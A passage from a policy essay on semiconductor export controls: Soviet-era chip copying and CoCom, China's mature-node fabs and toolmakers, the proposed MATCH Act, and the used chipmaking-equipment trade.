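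The Kiev engineers' chip has a substantially different layout from Intel's, although some blocks are similar. The engineers did not use the simplest way to copy a chip, which is to open the package, photograph each layer, and reproduce the pattern. Yakovlev compares this kind of redesign to translating a foreign book well, because the copy has to behave like the original while suiting the equipment in the local factory. The Kiev chip ran the same software as Intel's at the same 2 MHz, but it had a small fault, absent from Intel's version, in how it handled interruptions from other devices.

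Several plants in Ukraine and Russia made the chip, which became known as the 580 series, in plastic cases for civilian use and in ceramic and metal for special applications. Its transistors had features about 6 micrometres (6,000 nanometres) across. An improved version reduced them to 5 micrometres and ran at 2.5 MHz. The Office of the Secretary of Defense traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals, and reported that Soviet strategic and tactical military systems had used copies of a Texas Instruments family of simple logic chips since the mid-1970s.

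Later processors took more work to copy. Intel introduced the 8086, with about 29,000 transistors, in 1978, and Soviet engineers developed their version between 1982 and 1985. Yakovlev writes that the Soviet Union could not produce processors similar to the 80286 of 1982, which had 134,000 transistors, or the 80386 of 1985, which had 275,000. The Pentagon paper had predicted such trouble because a copyist would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together, and master the manufacturing steps.

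### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany also successfully copied a simple processor, the American Z80 of 1976. Its unlicensed version, the U880, reproduced even the original's undocumented instructions. Production began in 1980 and continued throughout the decade.

The government then tried to produce leading-edge chips. In September 1988 the head of the Zeiss combine presented East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, with the first samples of a one-megabit memory chip, which held about a million binary digits. Toshiba had begun mass-producing such chips two years earlier. The East Germans relied heavily on embargoed Western equipment, which the state security service and a special trading organisation obtained through middlemen.

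Cost estimates usually cover microelectronics as a whole and put investment in the second half of the 1980s at around 14 billion East German marks. That was about 850 marks per inhabitant, or roughly two-thirds of an average monthly wage. East Germany is commonly said to have made about 35,000 megabit chips, all in pilot production. A computer with one megabyte of memory needed eight, so this was enough for about 4,400 computers. Japanese companies were making millions of the chips each month. The previous generation, the 256-kilobit chip, reportedly cost East Germany 534 marks each to make when the world price was a few West German marks.

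### The size of the gap

American estimates of the Soviet lag differ partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measured | Estimated Western or US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985 | Microelectronics overall | 10–12 years in the mid-1970s, 4–6 years in 1985 |
| National Academies, 1987 | Most dual-use technologies | 5–10 years on average, and not closing |
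| CIA, 1987 | Copying a US chip and starting pilot production | More than 3 years |
| CIA, 1987 | Producing chips in series | At least 3–4 years |

The size of the Soviet lag depends on how it is measured. Kiev had prototypes of the 580 within four years of Intel's launch, at about the time the Pentagon put the overall gap at 10 to 12 years. A laboratory that can make a few working samples may still be many years from producing them cheaply and reliably. The Pentagon also had a reason to stress Soviet gains, because it wanted stricter controls, and Soviet officials had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors how much they had saved by collecting Western technology.

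The Soviet Union lagged further behind the West in production than in design. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) counted more than 25 types of Soviet microprocessor, but reported that yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) and quality were far below Western levels. The agency cited an estimate that Soviet factories, which had plenty of floor space, would have produced over ten times as many chips with American processes and equipment.

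Low yields do much more damage to large chips than to small ones. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer and any defect ruins the chip it lands on. If *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area, then

yield = *e*^(−*AD*)

Suppose a good line has one defect per square centimetre and a poor line has five. For a chip of 20 square millimetres, about the size of the 8080, the yield is 82% on the good line and 37% on the poor one. For a chip of 60 square millimetres, the yields are 55% and 5%. The poor line makes fewer than half as many working small chips as the good line, but only about an eleventh as many working large ones. Large memory chips also had finer features, which smaller specks of dust could ruin. An embargo on good equipment thus harms production of the simplest chips least.

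### Two readings of the record

The case that CoCom worked rests on the Soviet bloc's failure to match the West in advanced or mass-produced chips. Decades of spying and smuggling did not close the gap, and the National Academies suspected that dependence on outdated Western designs had preserved or even widened it. The CIA reasoned that copying guaranteed a lag of more than three years, since a Soviet factory needed at least that long to adapt an American chip. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller similarly argues that a country could copy a nuclear weapon and build the number it needed, but chips had to be made by the million, and their makers kept improving them.

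It is unclear how much of the lag CoCom caused. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy, treats the buyer's ability to absorb and spread imported technology as the most important question in the long run. The CIA found Soviet factories poorly equipped to do either. Ministries rewarded managers for meeting output quotas, so managers avoided new products, and customers had to accept what they were given. Personal computers alone involved 30 ministries. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* adds that officials feared computers could help opponents of the regime, and lists poor maintenance and quarrels between institutions among the causes of the lag.

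A Pentagon-sponsored study tried to isolate the effect of the controls by examining 79 refused applications to export important technology to the Soviet bloc. It estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The National Academies' panel gave the estimate little weight because the study assumed the Soviets went without the refused technology, without checking whether they could have obtained or used it in some other way. The controls probably made a poor system worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

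The case that CoCom failed starts from what the Soviet military needed. According to the CIA, Soviet weapons designers often used chips that were still prototypes, whereas American designers usually waited for full production. The Soviet designers could accept low yields and high costs because a missile programme needs far fewer chips than a consumer industry. The National Academies concluded that in many categories, deployed Soviet weapons were as modern as those of the West. Western weapons often lagged behind the commercial market, so the Soviets did not need the latest chips to match them.

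Soviet civilian industry had a much harder time. By 1984 only 7% of the machine tools it produced were numerically controlled, while computer-operated models made up more than 60% of Western production. Most of its "industrial robots" were simple manipulators that repeated preset movements. Weak management explains much of this, but one would also expect slow automation in a country that had few good chips and gave the best of them to its military. An embargo may slow the automation of a whole economy even if it fails to keep controllers out of a few thousand dangerous machines.

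### What a controller needs

For machine controllers, the military's success is the more important part of the record. A lag in years matters most when rivals compete to have the fastest processor, as they do in training AI. A valve controller only needs a chip that is good enough to run the valve, and once a country can make that chip, its lag behind the leading edge makes no difference.

The 580 was good enough for many machines. The 8080 design has no multiplication instruction, so software must build each multiplication from additions and shifts. If multiplying 16-bit numbers takes 1,000 clock cycles, one update of a PID loop would take about 4,000 cycles: 3,000 for its three multiplications and 1,000 for everything else. At 2 MHz, that is 2 milliseconds. A valve that needed 50 updates a second would occupy a tenth of the processor's time. A small drone that needed 1,000 updates a second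 on each of three axes would need six times the chip's computing capacity, so a 1970s copy could not fly one this way. The slower of the Pixhawk's two microcontrollers runs 12 times as fast, a speed that any modern fab can easily achieve.

The Soviet method of copying is also a problem for proof-gating. If Western chips had contained a circuit that refused unproven commands, the Kiev engineers could have left it out when they redrew the layout. Secret keys in the original chips would have protected machines that demanded a valid response from the chip, but not machines the Soviets designed themselves.

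CoCom also had no control over a production line once it was running. Its members could refuse to supply spare parts and new equipment, but the existing tools could keep making chips as long as engineers could maintain them. The Kvazar plant in Kyiv still had the 580 on its price list in July 2026, 52 years after Intel introduced the original.

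## Export controls on chipmaking tools and China's mature-node expansion

Since 2022, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have tried to slow China's chip industry by restricting the machines it can buy. Their rules are much narrower than CoCom's, targeting advanced chips, especially those for AI, and leaving Chinese fabs free to buy most of what they need for older ones. China has meanwhile built a great deal of mature-node capacity and a growing toolmaking industry. The MATCH Act, a bill still before Congress in early December 2026, would ban sales to China of the lithography machines that fabs normally use for 28-nanometre chips, but many microcontrollers can be made without those machines.

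### How a fab makes a 90-nanometre microcontroller

A microcontroller of this kind has about 30 patterned layers. The fab repeats the cycle of coating, lithography and etching for each layer, using a different type of machine for each step. Furnaces grow thin films of insulating oxide on the wafers, and ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Deposition machines add films of insulator or metal, polishing machines flatten them, and cleaning machines remove particles before the next layer. Inspection and measuring machines detect defects and check that each layer lines up with the last. The flash memory that stores a microcontroller's program adds several layers but needs no unusual tools.

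The finest pattern of lines a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

half-pitch = *k*₁λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor *k*₁ falls as engineers improve the process, but it cannot go below 0.25. The table uses 0.35, which a competent fab can sustain in production.

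| Lithography machine | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch | Nodes that typically rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-line (mercury lamp) | 365 nm | 0.65 | 197 nm | 350 nm and older |
| KrF laser, dry DUV | 248 nm | 0.80 | 109 nm | 250 to 130 nm |
| ArF laser, dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 90 and 65 nm |
| ArF laser, immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 45 to 28 nm |

At the 90-nanometre node, the tightest wiring has a half-pitch of about 110 to 120 nanometres. A dry ArF machine can print this easily, and a good KrF machine can barely do it. The transistors' gates are narrower, but a fab can print them wider than needed and then trim them by etching. The boundaries between nodes are also somewhat flexible because fabs can expose a layer more than once. Intel exposed the most difficult layer twice to make its 45-nanometre processors without immersion, and Chinese fabs use repeated exposures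 on immersion machines to get well below 28 nanometres.

A small fab needs few lithography machines. A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 30 layers each, needs 300,000 exposures a month. A machine that handles 100 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month can do 60,000. If eight layers require dry ArF, two dry ArF machines can handle those, and four KrF or i-line machines can handle the other 22. ASML alone sold 271 machines of these three types in 2023, so the line's six machines amount to about eight days of its sales. Nikon also makes all three types, and Canon makes i-line and KrF machines.

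### What the three governments restrict

The American controls of October 2022 mostly depended on what a fab made. A Chinese fab producing advanced chips needed a licence for almost any American equipment. For logic chips, such as processors, "advanced" meant 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or any chip with FinFETs (transistors that stand up from the surface like fins). American citizens also needed a licence to help such a fab. Fabs that made only older chips could keep buying many of the same machines. The technology site Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese chipmakers could obtain advanced tools by ordering them for their outdated fabs.

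Japan and the Netherlands instead listed particular machines, which need a licence whatever the Chinese buyer intends to make.

| Date | Country | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for most American equipment going to advanced fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including immersion lithography and some deposition, etching and cleaning tools |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i onwards |
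| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | 24 more types of equipment, and 140 more companies under restriction |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection tools |

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, notes.

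The United States also restricts individual companies through its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has been on the list since December 2020, but the strictest licensing policy applied only to equipment needed for 10 nanometres and below. The United States added the lithography company SMEE to the list in 2022 and the toolmaker Naura in 2024.

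Under these rules, a Chinese fab can buy lithography machines for 65 nanometres and above without a Dutch or Japanese licence. Most of the restricted deposition and etching tools are used to make structures smaller or more complicated than those in a 90-nanometre microcontroller. At 28 nanometres, a fab normally needs immersion lithography, so it has to get a licence, use machines it already owns or buy an older model that is not on the control lists. Companies on the US Entity List have more difficulty getting American equipment for any node.

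The allies also differ on maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the American toolmakers KLA, Lam and Applied Materials may not service equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, including machines that their governments would no longer let them sell. Washington has made no substantive change to its equipment controls since December 2024, and the difference in servicing rules is one of the main reasons Congress took up the subject.

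### China's mature-node capacity

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China now has about half of the world's mature-node capacity and that its capacity grew four times faster than global demand between 2014 and 2025. Other estimates are lower. In late 2023 TrendForce put China's share of mature foundry capacity at 29% and expected 33% by 2027. A few months later it gave 31% for 2023 and forecast 39% for 2027. SEMI, which counts all nodes and includes memory, forecast in 2024 that Chinese chipmakers would have 30% of world capacity in 2025, or 10.1 million of 33.7 million wafers a month.

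Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. TrendForce's figures cover foundries and leave out companies such as Texas Instruments and Infineon, which manufacture chips they design themselves. If China had 40% of foundry capacity but only 20% of these other companies' capacity, and the other companies had 60% as much capacity as the foundries, China's combined share would be (40 + 12) / 160, or 32.5%. An estimate may also count all the fabs in China or only those that Chinese companies own. Some include capacity that a company has announced but not yet equipped. Wafer size matters too, because a 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one. SEMI converts everything to 200-millimetre equivalents, but a simple count of wafers would overstate the capacity of countries with older fabs. CSIS gives no node threshold for its estimate of one half, so it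 is hard to compare with the others.

China's largest foundries have stayed busy so far, although many analysts expected the country's expansion to produce a glut. SMIC used about 96% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2025, and Hua Hong, the second largest, ran slightly above its rated capacity. In January 2026 TrendForce forecast that the world's 200-millimetre capacity would shrink by 2.4% that year because TSMC and Samsung were retiring old lines. It expected average utilization of 85 to 90% and price increases of 5 to 20% at some foundries. If Taiwanese and South Korean firms keep leaving the oldest nodes, China's share will rise even without new fabs.

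China is expanding its mature-node capacity. Hua Hong started production at a new 300-millimetre fab in Wuxi around the end of 2024, with a planned capacity of 83,000 wafers a month at 40 to 65 nanometres. By wafer area, that is nearly 19 times the capacity of a small 200-millimetre line that could supply microcontrollers for 110 million drones. In 2024, STMicroelectronics, which makes the main processor of the Pixhawk drone flight controller, arranged for Hua Hong to produce some of its 40-nanometre microcontrollers in China.

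### China's toolmakers

Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10 to 15% of the chipmaking equipment that Chinese fabs bought. CSIS reports that their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, exceeding the government's 30% target. Their progress varies greatly between steps of the manufacturing process.

| Step | Chinese suppliers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Oxidation and diffusion furnaces | Naura | Reportedly 60% of those serving SMIC's 28 nm production |
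| Etching | AMEC, Naura | Local firms have about 40% of the home market |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | Also about 40% |
| Cleaning | ACM Research, Naura | Well established at mature nodes |
| Polishing | Hwatsing | Well established at mature nodes |
| Coating and developing | Kingsemi | Growing, against strong Japanese competition |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse | Very small share |
| Lithography | SMEE | Very small share, with no immersion machine in volume production |

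These shares are hard to reconcile. Suppose a fab spends a third of its equipment budget on lithography, inspection and measurement, 40% on etching and deposition, and 27% on everything else. If Chinese suppliers sold almost nothing in the first group and had 40% of the second, the second group would account for 16 percentage points of their overall 35% share. The other 19 points would have to come from the remaining 27% of the budget, where they would need a share of about 70%, higher than even Naura's reported share of furnaces. The sources probably define the market differently, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single percentage.

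Lithography is China's weakest area in chipmaking tools, though the weakness matters less at 90 nanometres than at 28. SMEE's product range includes i-line and KrF machines and a dry ArF machine with a resolution of 90 nanometres. In September 2024 China's industry ministry listed a domestic dry ArF machine with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay error (the misalignment between layers) of up to 8 nanometres. Printing fine lines is of little use if successive layers do not line up, and ASML's machines align them more accurately, process more wafers per hour and break down less. But a government that badly wanted its own supply of microcontrollers could accept slow machines and wasted wafers, as Soviet weapons designers accepted low yields.

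Export controls seem to explain China's progress in chipmaking tools better than its growth in mature-node capacity. CSIS's Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls solved a problem Beijing had failed to solve with money. The government had channelled an estimated $150 billion into the industry since 2014, but Chinese fabs preferred better foreign tools, and domestic toolmakers could not improve without customers. Once the fabs feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had a reason to buy from Naura or AMEC. The timing supports this explanation for tools, but the growth in mature-node capacity that CSIS measures starts in 2014, eight years before the first controls. Subsidies and purchasing mandates would probably have produced much of that growth without the controls.

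### The MATCH Act as introduced

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act on 2 April 2026, with ten original cosponsors from both parties. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version a few days later. The bill has two main parts, one about machines and one about companies.

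The first part would restrict certain machines throughout China and a few other countries, including Russia and Iran. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers all immersion DUV machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". It also covers cryogenic etching, cobalt deposition, and tools for making vertical connections through stacked chips. Other equipment would be restricted if no country of concern produced it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt from this part.

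The second part would cut off "covered facilities". These include any plant that makes advanced chips in a country of concern. They also include any plant, whatever it makes, that is connected to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong, or any Chinese manufacturer of chipmaking equipment. Covering the equipment manufacturers would make it harder for Naura or SMEE to import components for their own machines. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* explains that lawmakers wanted to stop the five chip companies from buying equipment for an older plant and later moving it to a more advanced one.

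Covered facilities would also lose servicing, which the bill defines broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates and remote advice on faults. Of all the controls proposed so far, this one would most affect machines that China already owns.

The bill would give American diplomats 150 days to persuade allied countries that make such equipment to adopt equivalent controls, and the administration could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally refused, the United States would claim jurisdiction over its companies' exports, partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. Any American content could be enough for the United States to claim jurisdiction, and almost every advanced machine has some. Both the restrictions and the duty to impose them would expire after five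 years, so the Act would bind only one or two administrations, although ChinaTalk expects it to make existing controls almost immutable.

### Amendments and the defence bill

Sponsors scaled back the bill within weeks, after allies and American technology companies objected, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. They dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools but kept the one on immersion lithography. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 36 to 8, according to BillTrack50.

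The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which is less strict in several ways. It gives allies 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. It replaces a policy of denying licences with a "presumption of denial", so officials could make exceptions, and it requires a licence for servicing without requiring officials to refuse it. The agencies would also have more discretion over which equipment and plants to restrict. In June, Baumgartner offered a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

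By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The MATCH Act was not law on 5 December 2026. Congress was still trying to add it to the final defence bill and expected to vote before the holiday recess (Taiwanese news report by 葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). News reports in November and December still gave the allies' deadline as 150 days, although the House texts had changed it to 240. If the president signed the law at the end of December, the deadline would fall in late May 2027 under the 150-day limit or late August under the 240-day limit. The full extension in the House text would postpone it to late October. Chinese fabs could use that time to stockpile machines, a risk acknowledged in both House versions.

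### The case for the Act and the objections

Supporters argue that China depends on foreign tools and that existing controls have gaps. House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without the most critical machines and probably would not be able to for years. This may be true of the advanced chips he was discussing, but it is already false of 90-nanometre chips. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, stressed fairness to American companies in Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. ChinaTalk reports that servicing can provide up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income, and American firms had to give up some of that business while their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept theirs.

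The Dutch government mainly objects to the MATCH Act's reach. A foreign ministry spokesperson said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress in early December (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026). Dutch members of parliament had already written to Congress that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead they were meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

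The Netherlands also has a commercial interest. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the at-risk sales at up to $9 billion. 葉 reports that JPMorgan estimated the controls could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster.

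Dassen's argument resembles that of the CSIS paper, which objects to the controls in general and argues that any short-term advantage may not last. ChinaTalk finds this argument weak. It accepts that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though China might struggle to build enough of them, but it sees no comparable replacement for ASML's lithography machines. Both views are plausible because they concern different tools. A ban would probably speed up China's switch to domestic etching machines, which its fabs can already buy, and delay its progress in immersion lithography by years.

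The effect of a servicing ban is more uncertain. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' fabs to recalibrate machines and swap worn parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that without these engineers, the advanced tools could stop working within a year. But most of the engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the fabs. Replacement parts would be harder to find than engineers. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser light source, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, although the Chinese firm RSLaser might be able to supply one.

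The MATCH Act would also test how far the United States can pressure its allies. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop American companies and their European subsidiaries from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Washington gave up within months. ChinaTalk considers the present dispute less serious because negotiations have gone on for years and the Netherlands and Japan already tolerate some American enforcement against smuggling. Each CoCom member could veto a new control. The MATCH Act would remove that veto in practice, but the United States would then have to be willing to punish ASML, even though American AI chips depend on the company's EUV machines.

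### A 90-nanometre fab under the Act

The countrywide ban on immersion lithography would not stop a fab from making microcontrollers at 90 nanometres or above, since it could use dry lithography machines for every layer. Regulators probably had newer uses of cobalt in mind when they first banned cobalt deposition equipment, but the original ban might have caused some trouble for older processes too, because many chips from the 180- to 90-nanometre generations have a thin film of a cobalt compound where wires meet the transistors. A fab could switch to nickel or buy a deposition machine from Naura, but it would have to requalify its process.

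Who owns the fab would matter more than its node. The table assumes that each fab makes only mature-node chips.

| Fab in China | Act as introduced | Amended House version |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Loses American-linked equipment, parts and servicing | Probably loses equipment and parts; servicing needs a licence |
| Hua Hong | Same as SMIC | Probably unaffected at 90 nm |
| Other Chinese company | Loses only equipment on the countrywide list | Same, with a list that agencies would choose |
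| Existing foreign-owned fab | Exempt from the countrywide list | Exempt from the countrywide list |

The entries for the amended version rely on ChinaTalk's description, in which the company-based restrictions cover only SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, along with all advanced Chinese fabs. The original would have done far more damage to microcontroller production because it applied to SMIC and Hua Hong at every node. It could even have affected fabs outside China, because its definition of a covered facility extends to companies with a "technology transfer or collaboration agreement" with a named firm, and this part of the definition has no geographical limit. Read literally, it might have included STMicroelectronics' European fabs because of the company's deal with Hua Hong. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, but the possibility shows how entangled Chinese and Western microcontroller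 production has become.

Neither version would directly restrict dry lithography for a Chinese company with no ties to the named firms. The amended text gives regulators discretion that they could use to come closer to such a restriction without a new law from Congress. It lists deep ultraviolet light sources as a possible chokepoint, and dry KrF and ArF machines also use these lasers. Restricting replacement lasers throughout China could gradually disable much of the country's older lithography equipment, not only its immersion machines. But the text directs agencies to look for equipment that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and RSLaser would be trying to make lasers that meet that standard as soon as possible. Fabs could also turn to used machines and stored spares.

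A government that wanted proof-gating would need a different rule. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern the fab gives it, so it cannot ensure that a chip includes a proof gate. ASML could refuse to sell to or service any fab that made ungated microcontrollers, and it would usually know where its newer machines were because its engineers service them. Inspectors would still have to examine the chip designs at each fab. Nikon, Canon and the Dutch, Japanese and American governments would have to cooperate for as long as the rule lasted, and even then SMEE could supply a fab that needed only six machines.

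## The trade in used chipmaking equipment

A fab can make older kinds of chips with used machines. When chipmakers move to a newer process, they often sell their unwanted equipment to other companies, which use it to make simpler chips. Controls on new machines therefore miss the large supply of machines that fabs around the world already own and may one day sell.

### How long the machines last

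ASML (2025) reports in its annual report that 95% of the lithography systems it sold over the past 30 years were still in use at the end of 2025. Many of those systems were sold recently, so the figure is a poor guide to the oldest machines. The PAS 5500, a model family from 1991, is a better test. Since 2009, ASML has built these machines only from the cores of used ones. Hofman (2021) reports in *Three decades of PAS 5500*, an article on ASML's website, that more than 90% of those ever built were still working in some form.

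ASML gives approximate numbers for four older families, which add up to about 5,000 machines.

| Family | Machines | Type | ASML's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAS 5500 | 1,800 | Dry, mostly for 200 mm wafers | Refurbishment, and service until at least 2035 |
| TWINSCAN AT | 200 | Almost all dry | Spare parts for as long as possible, then retirement |
| TWINSCAN XT | 2,000 | Mostly dry | Refurbishment |
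| TWINSCAN NXT:1950 to NXT:1980 | 1,000 | Immersion | Refurbishment |

If 54 small production lines could make all the world's microcontrollers, and each needed six lithography machines, they would need 324 in total. More than five times that many PAS 5500s exist. Nearly all of them are in use, and lines running older processes would need more machines because their chips would be larger. Still, a determined buyer would need only a small part of the existing stock.

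Old machines keep their value partly because of wafer size. Leading chipmakers began moving from 200- to 300-millimetre wafers around 2000, but a fab cannot easily switch one machine at a time, because nearly all its tools must handle the same wafers. A company that makes sensors, power chips or microcontrollers profitably on 200-millimetre wafers has little reason to replace everything, so it looks for more 200-millimetre tools. By SEMI's forecasts, 200-millimetre fabs have a little over a fifth of the world's capacity by wafer area.

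ASML's refurbishment business is fairly small. ASML (2026) reports sales of 27 used and 300 new lithography systems in 2025, and 38 used and 380 new ones in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it sold 12 refurbished systems and 67 new ones, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. At six machines per line, the used systems sold in 2025 would have equipped four small lines. ASML has refurbished and resold more than 600 systems, but chipmakers and dealers also sell machines without its involvement.

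### Two sales

Hofman traces one machine through three owners. ASML sold it to the American memory maker Micron in 1996, when it could print features of 350 nanometres, fine enough for the most difficult layers of Micron's chips. As newer machines arrived, Micron moved its older ones to less demanding layers. After the industry switched to 300-millimetre wafers, Micron sold off its 200-millimetre equipment over several years. An investment bank that leased and resold chipmaking tools found a buyer for this machine, which was then used to make radio-frequency modules.

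ASML later got the machine back, upgraded it to print 280-nanometre features on up to 100 wafers an hour, and sold it to a company that makes chips for virtual reality. Hofman considers this history typical. A leading chipmaker may use a lithography machine for 10 to 15 years before selling it to a company that makes sensors or other specialised chips.

Whole production lines are also sold used. In 2009 Texas Instruments paid $172.5 million for the tools of a memory plant in Virginia whose owner, Qimonda, had gone bankrupt. It moved them to a building in Richardson, Texas, that it had finished years earlier but never equipped, and began making analog chips there the following year. Texas Instruments expected the first phase of the plant to produce more than $1 billion worth of chips a year, about six times the price of the tools, but it already had the building, the chip designs, the engineers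 and the customers.

### Sellers, buyers and prices

Dealers are making used equipment easier to find. SurplusGLOBAL (2026), a South Korean dealer, says it offers more than $1 billion worth of tools and parts from chipmakers and other sellers. It says it lists about 200,000 types of parts, plans to list two million by 2030, runs online auctions for packaging equipment, and recently opened a shop on the Chinese app WeChat. 박 (2026) reports in *세계 최대 반도체 중고장비·부품 마켓, 용인서 문 연다* that the company has also completed a site of about 43,000 square metres in Yongin, near Seoul, with a whole floor for parts. Fabs have often had to contact one supplier after another to find a single part for a stopped machine.

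Estimates of the market's size vary widely. LP Information's *Global Second-hand Semiconductor Equipment Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) gives $4.3 billion for 2025, while the *Global Second Hand Semiconductor Equipment Market Research Report 2025* gives $10.2 billion for 2024. Both include equipment for packaging and testing chips. SEMI (2026) put total equipment sales at $117.1 billion in 2024 and $135.1 billion in 2025, so used tools were worth about 3% of the same year's total by the lower estimate and 9% by the higher one. Neither estimate is very reliable, and good data on China's share of purchases are even harder to find.

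Chinese demand has raised the price of used equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Prices of Used Semi Tools Soar as China Ups Investments* describes a steep rise during an earlier chip boom, when new equipment was scarce and especially hard for companies such as SMIC to get.

The AI boom has made used tools scarce again. In August 2026, 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] “신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, reported that new tools were taking more than a year to arrive, so used ones had become the practical way to start a production line early. But Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory makers, were keeping machines they would once have sold and using them for mature-node chips or advanced packaging. Chinese chipmakers, which had relied on used tools to make up for limits on new foreign equipment, were competing for them with buyers equipping new fabs in India and Vietnam. By November, chipmakers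 were negotiating for new equipment that would not arrive for three years, according to 권 (2026), in *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다*.

A Chinese fab that can get neither new nor used foreign tools may buy Chinese ones. According to figures from the Chinese research firm Jiwei, cited by 이 (2026) in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, domestic tools make up 35% of those installed in China's fabs but only 23% of spending on new equipment. This may explain why the 35% that CSIS reported seemed too high for a share of spending. If Chinese suppliers had 23% of spending, including 16 points from etching and deposition, they would have to win only about a quarter of the budget outside those two steps and their weakest areas, rather than 70%.

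### How export law treats a used machine

Export rules usually depend on what a machine can do, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will make with it, so a used machine generally needs the same licence as a new one of the same model. American law can still apply to American equipment when a foreign owner resells it abroad.

Most old machines fall outside the technical limits because governments designed those limits to cover equipment for advanced chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of countries that replaced CoCom, controls deep ultraviolet lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller. By its formula, the smallest features are 73 nanometres for the best dry machines and 50 nanometres for immersion machines, so the Netherlands had to add its own rules to cover immersion machines.

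A machine below these limits may still need a licence if the buyer is on the US Entity List or plans to make advanced chips. ASML can also convert a machine to another model or wavelength during refurbishment, which may put it under a different rule.

Uncertainty about these rules has restricted the trade more than the rules require. In March 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling used equipment for fear of breaking American controls. Three dealers said the companies had been storing machines in warehouses since 2022, according to Mobile World Live. Another source told the newspaper that some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia. PhoneArena's *Samsung, SK Hynix restrain from selling old chipmaking equipment* reports that the companies also worried that even ten-year-old machines could be adapted to make advanced chips. Samsung said only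 that it followed US export rules, according to The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*.

Washington thus reduced the supply of used tools without banning most of them. But it could not rely on this for long, because storing machines costs money and their owners can change their minds. SK Hynix had already started selling some again because it was running out of space.

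### What a buyer still needs

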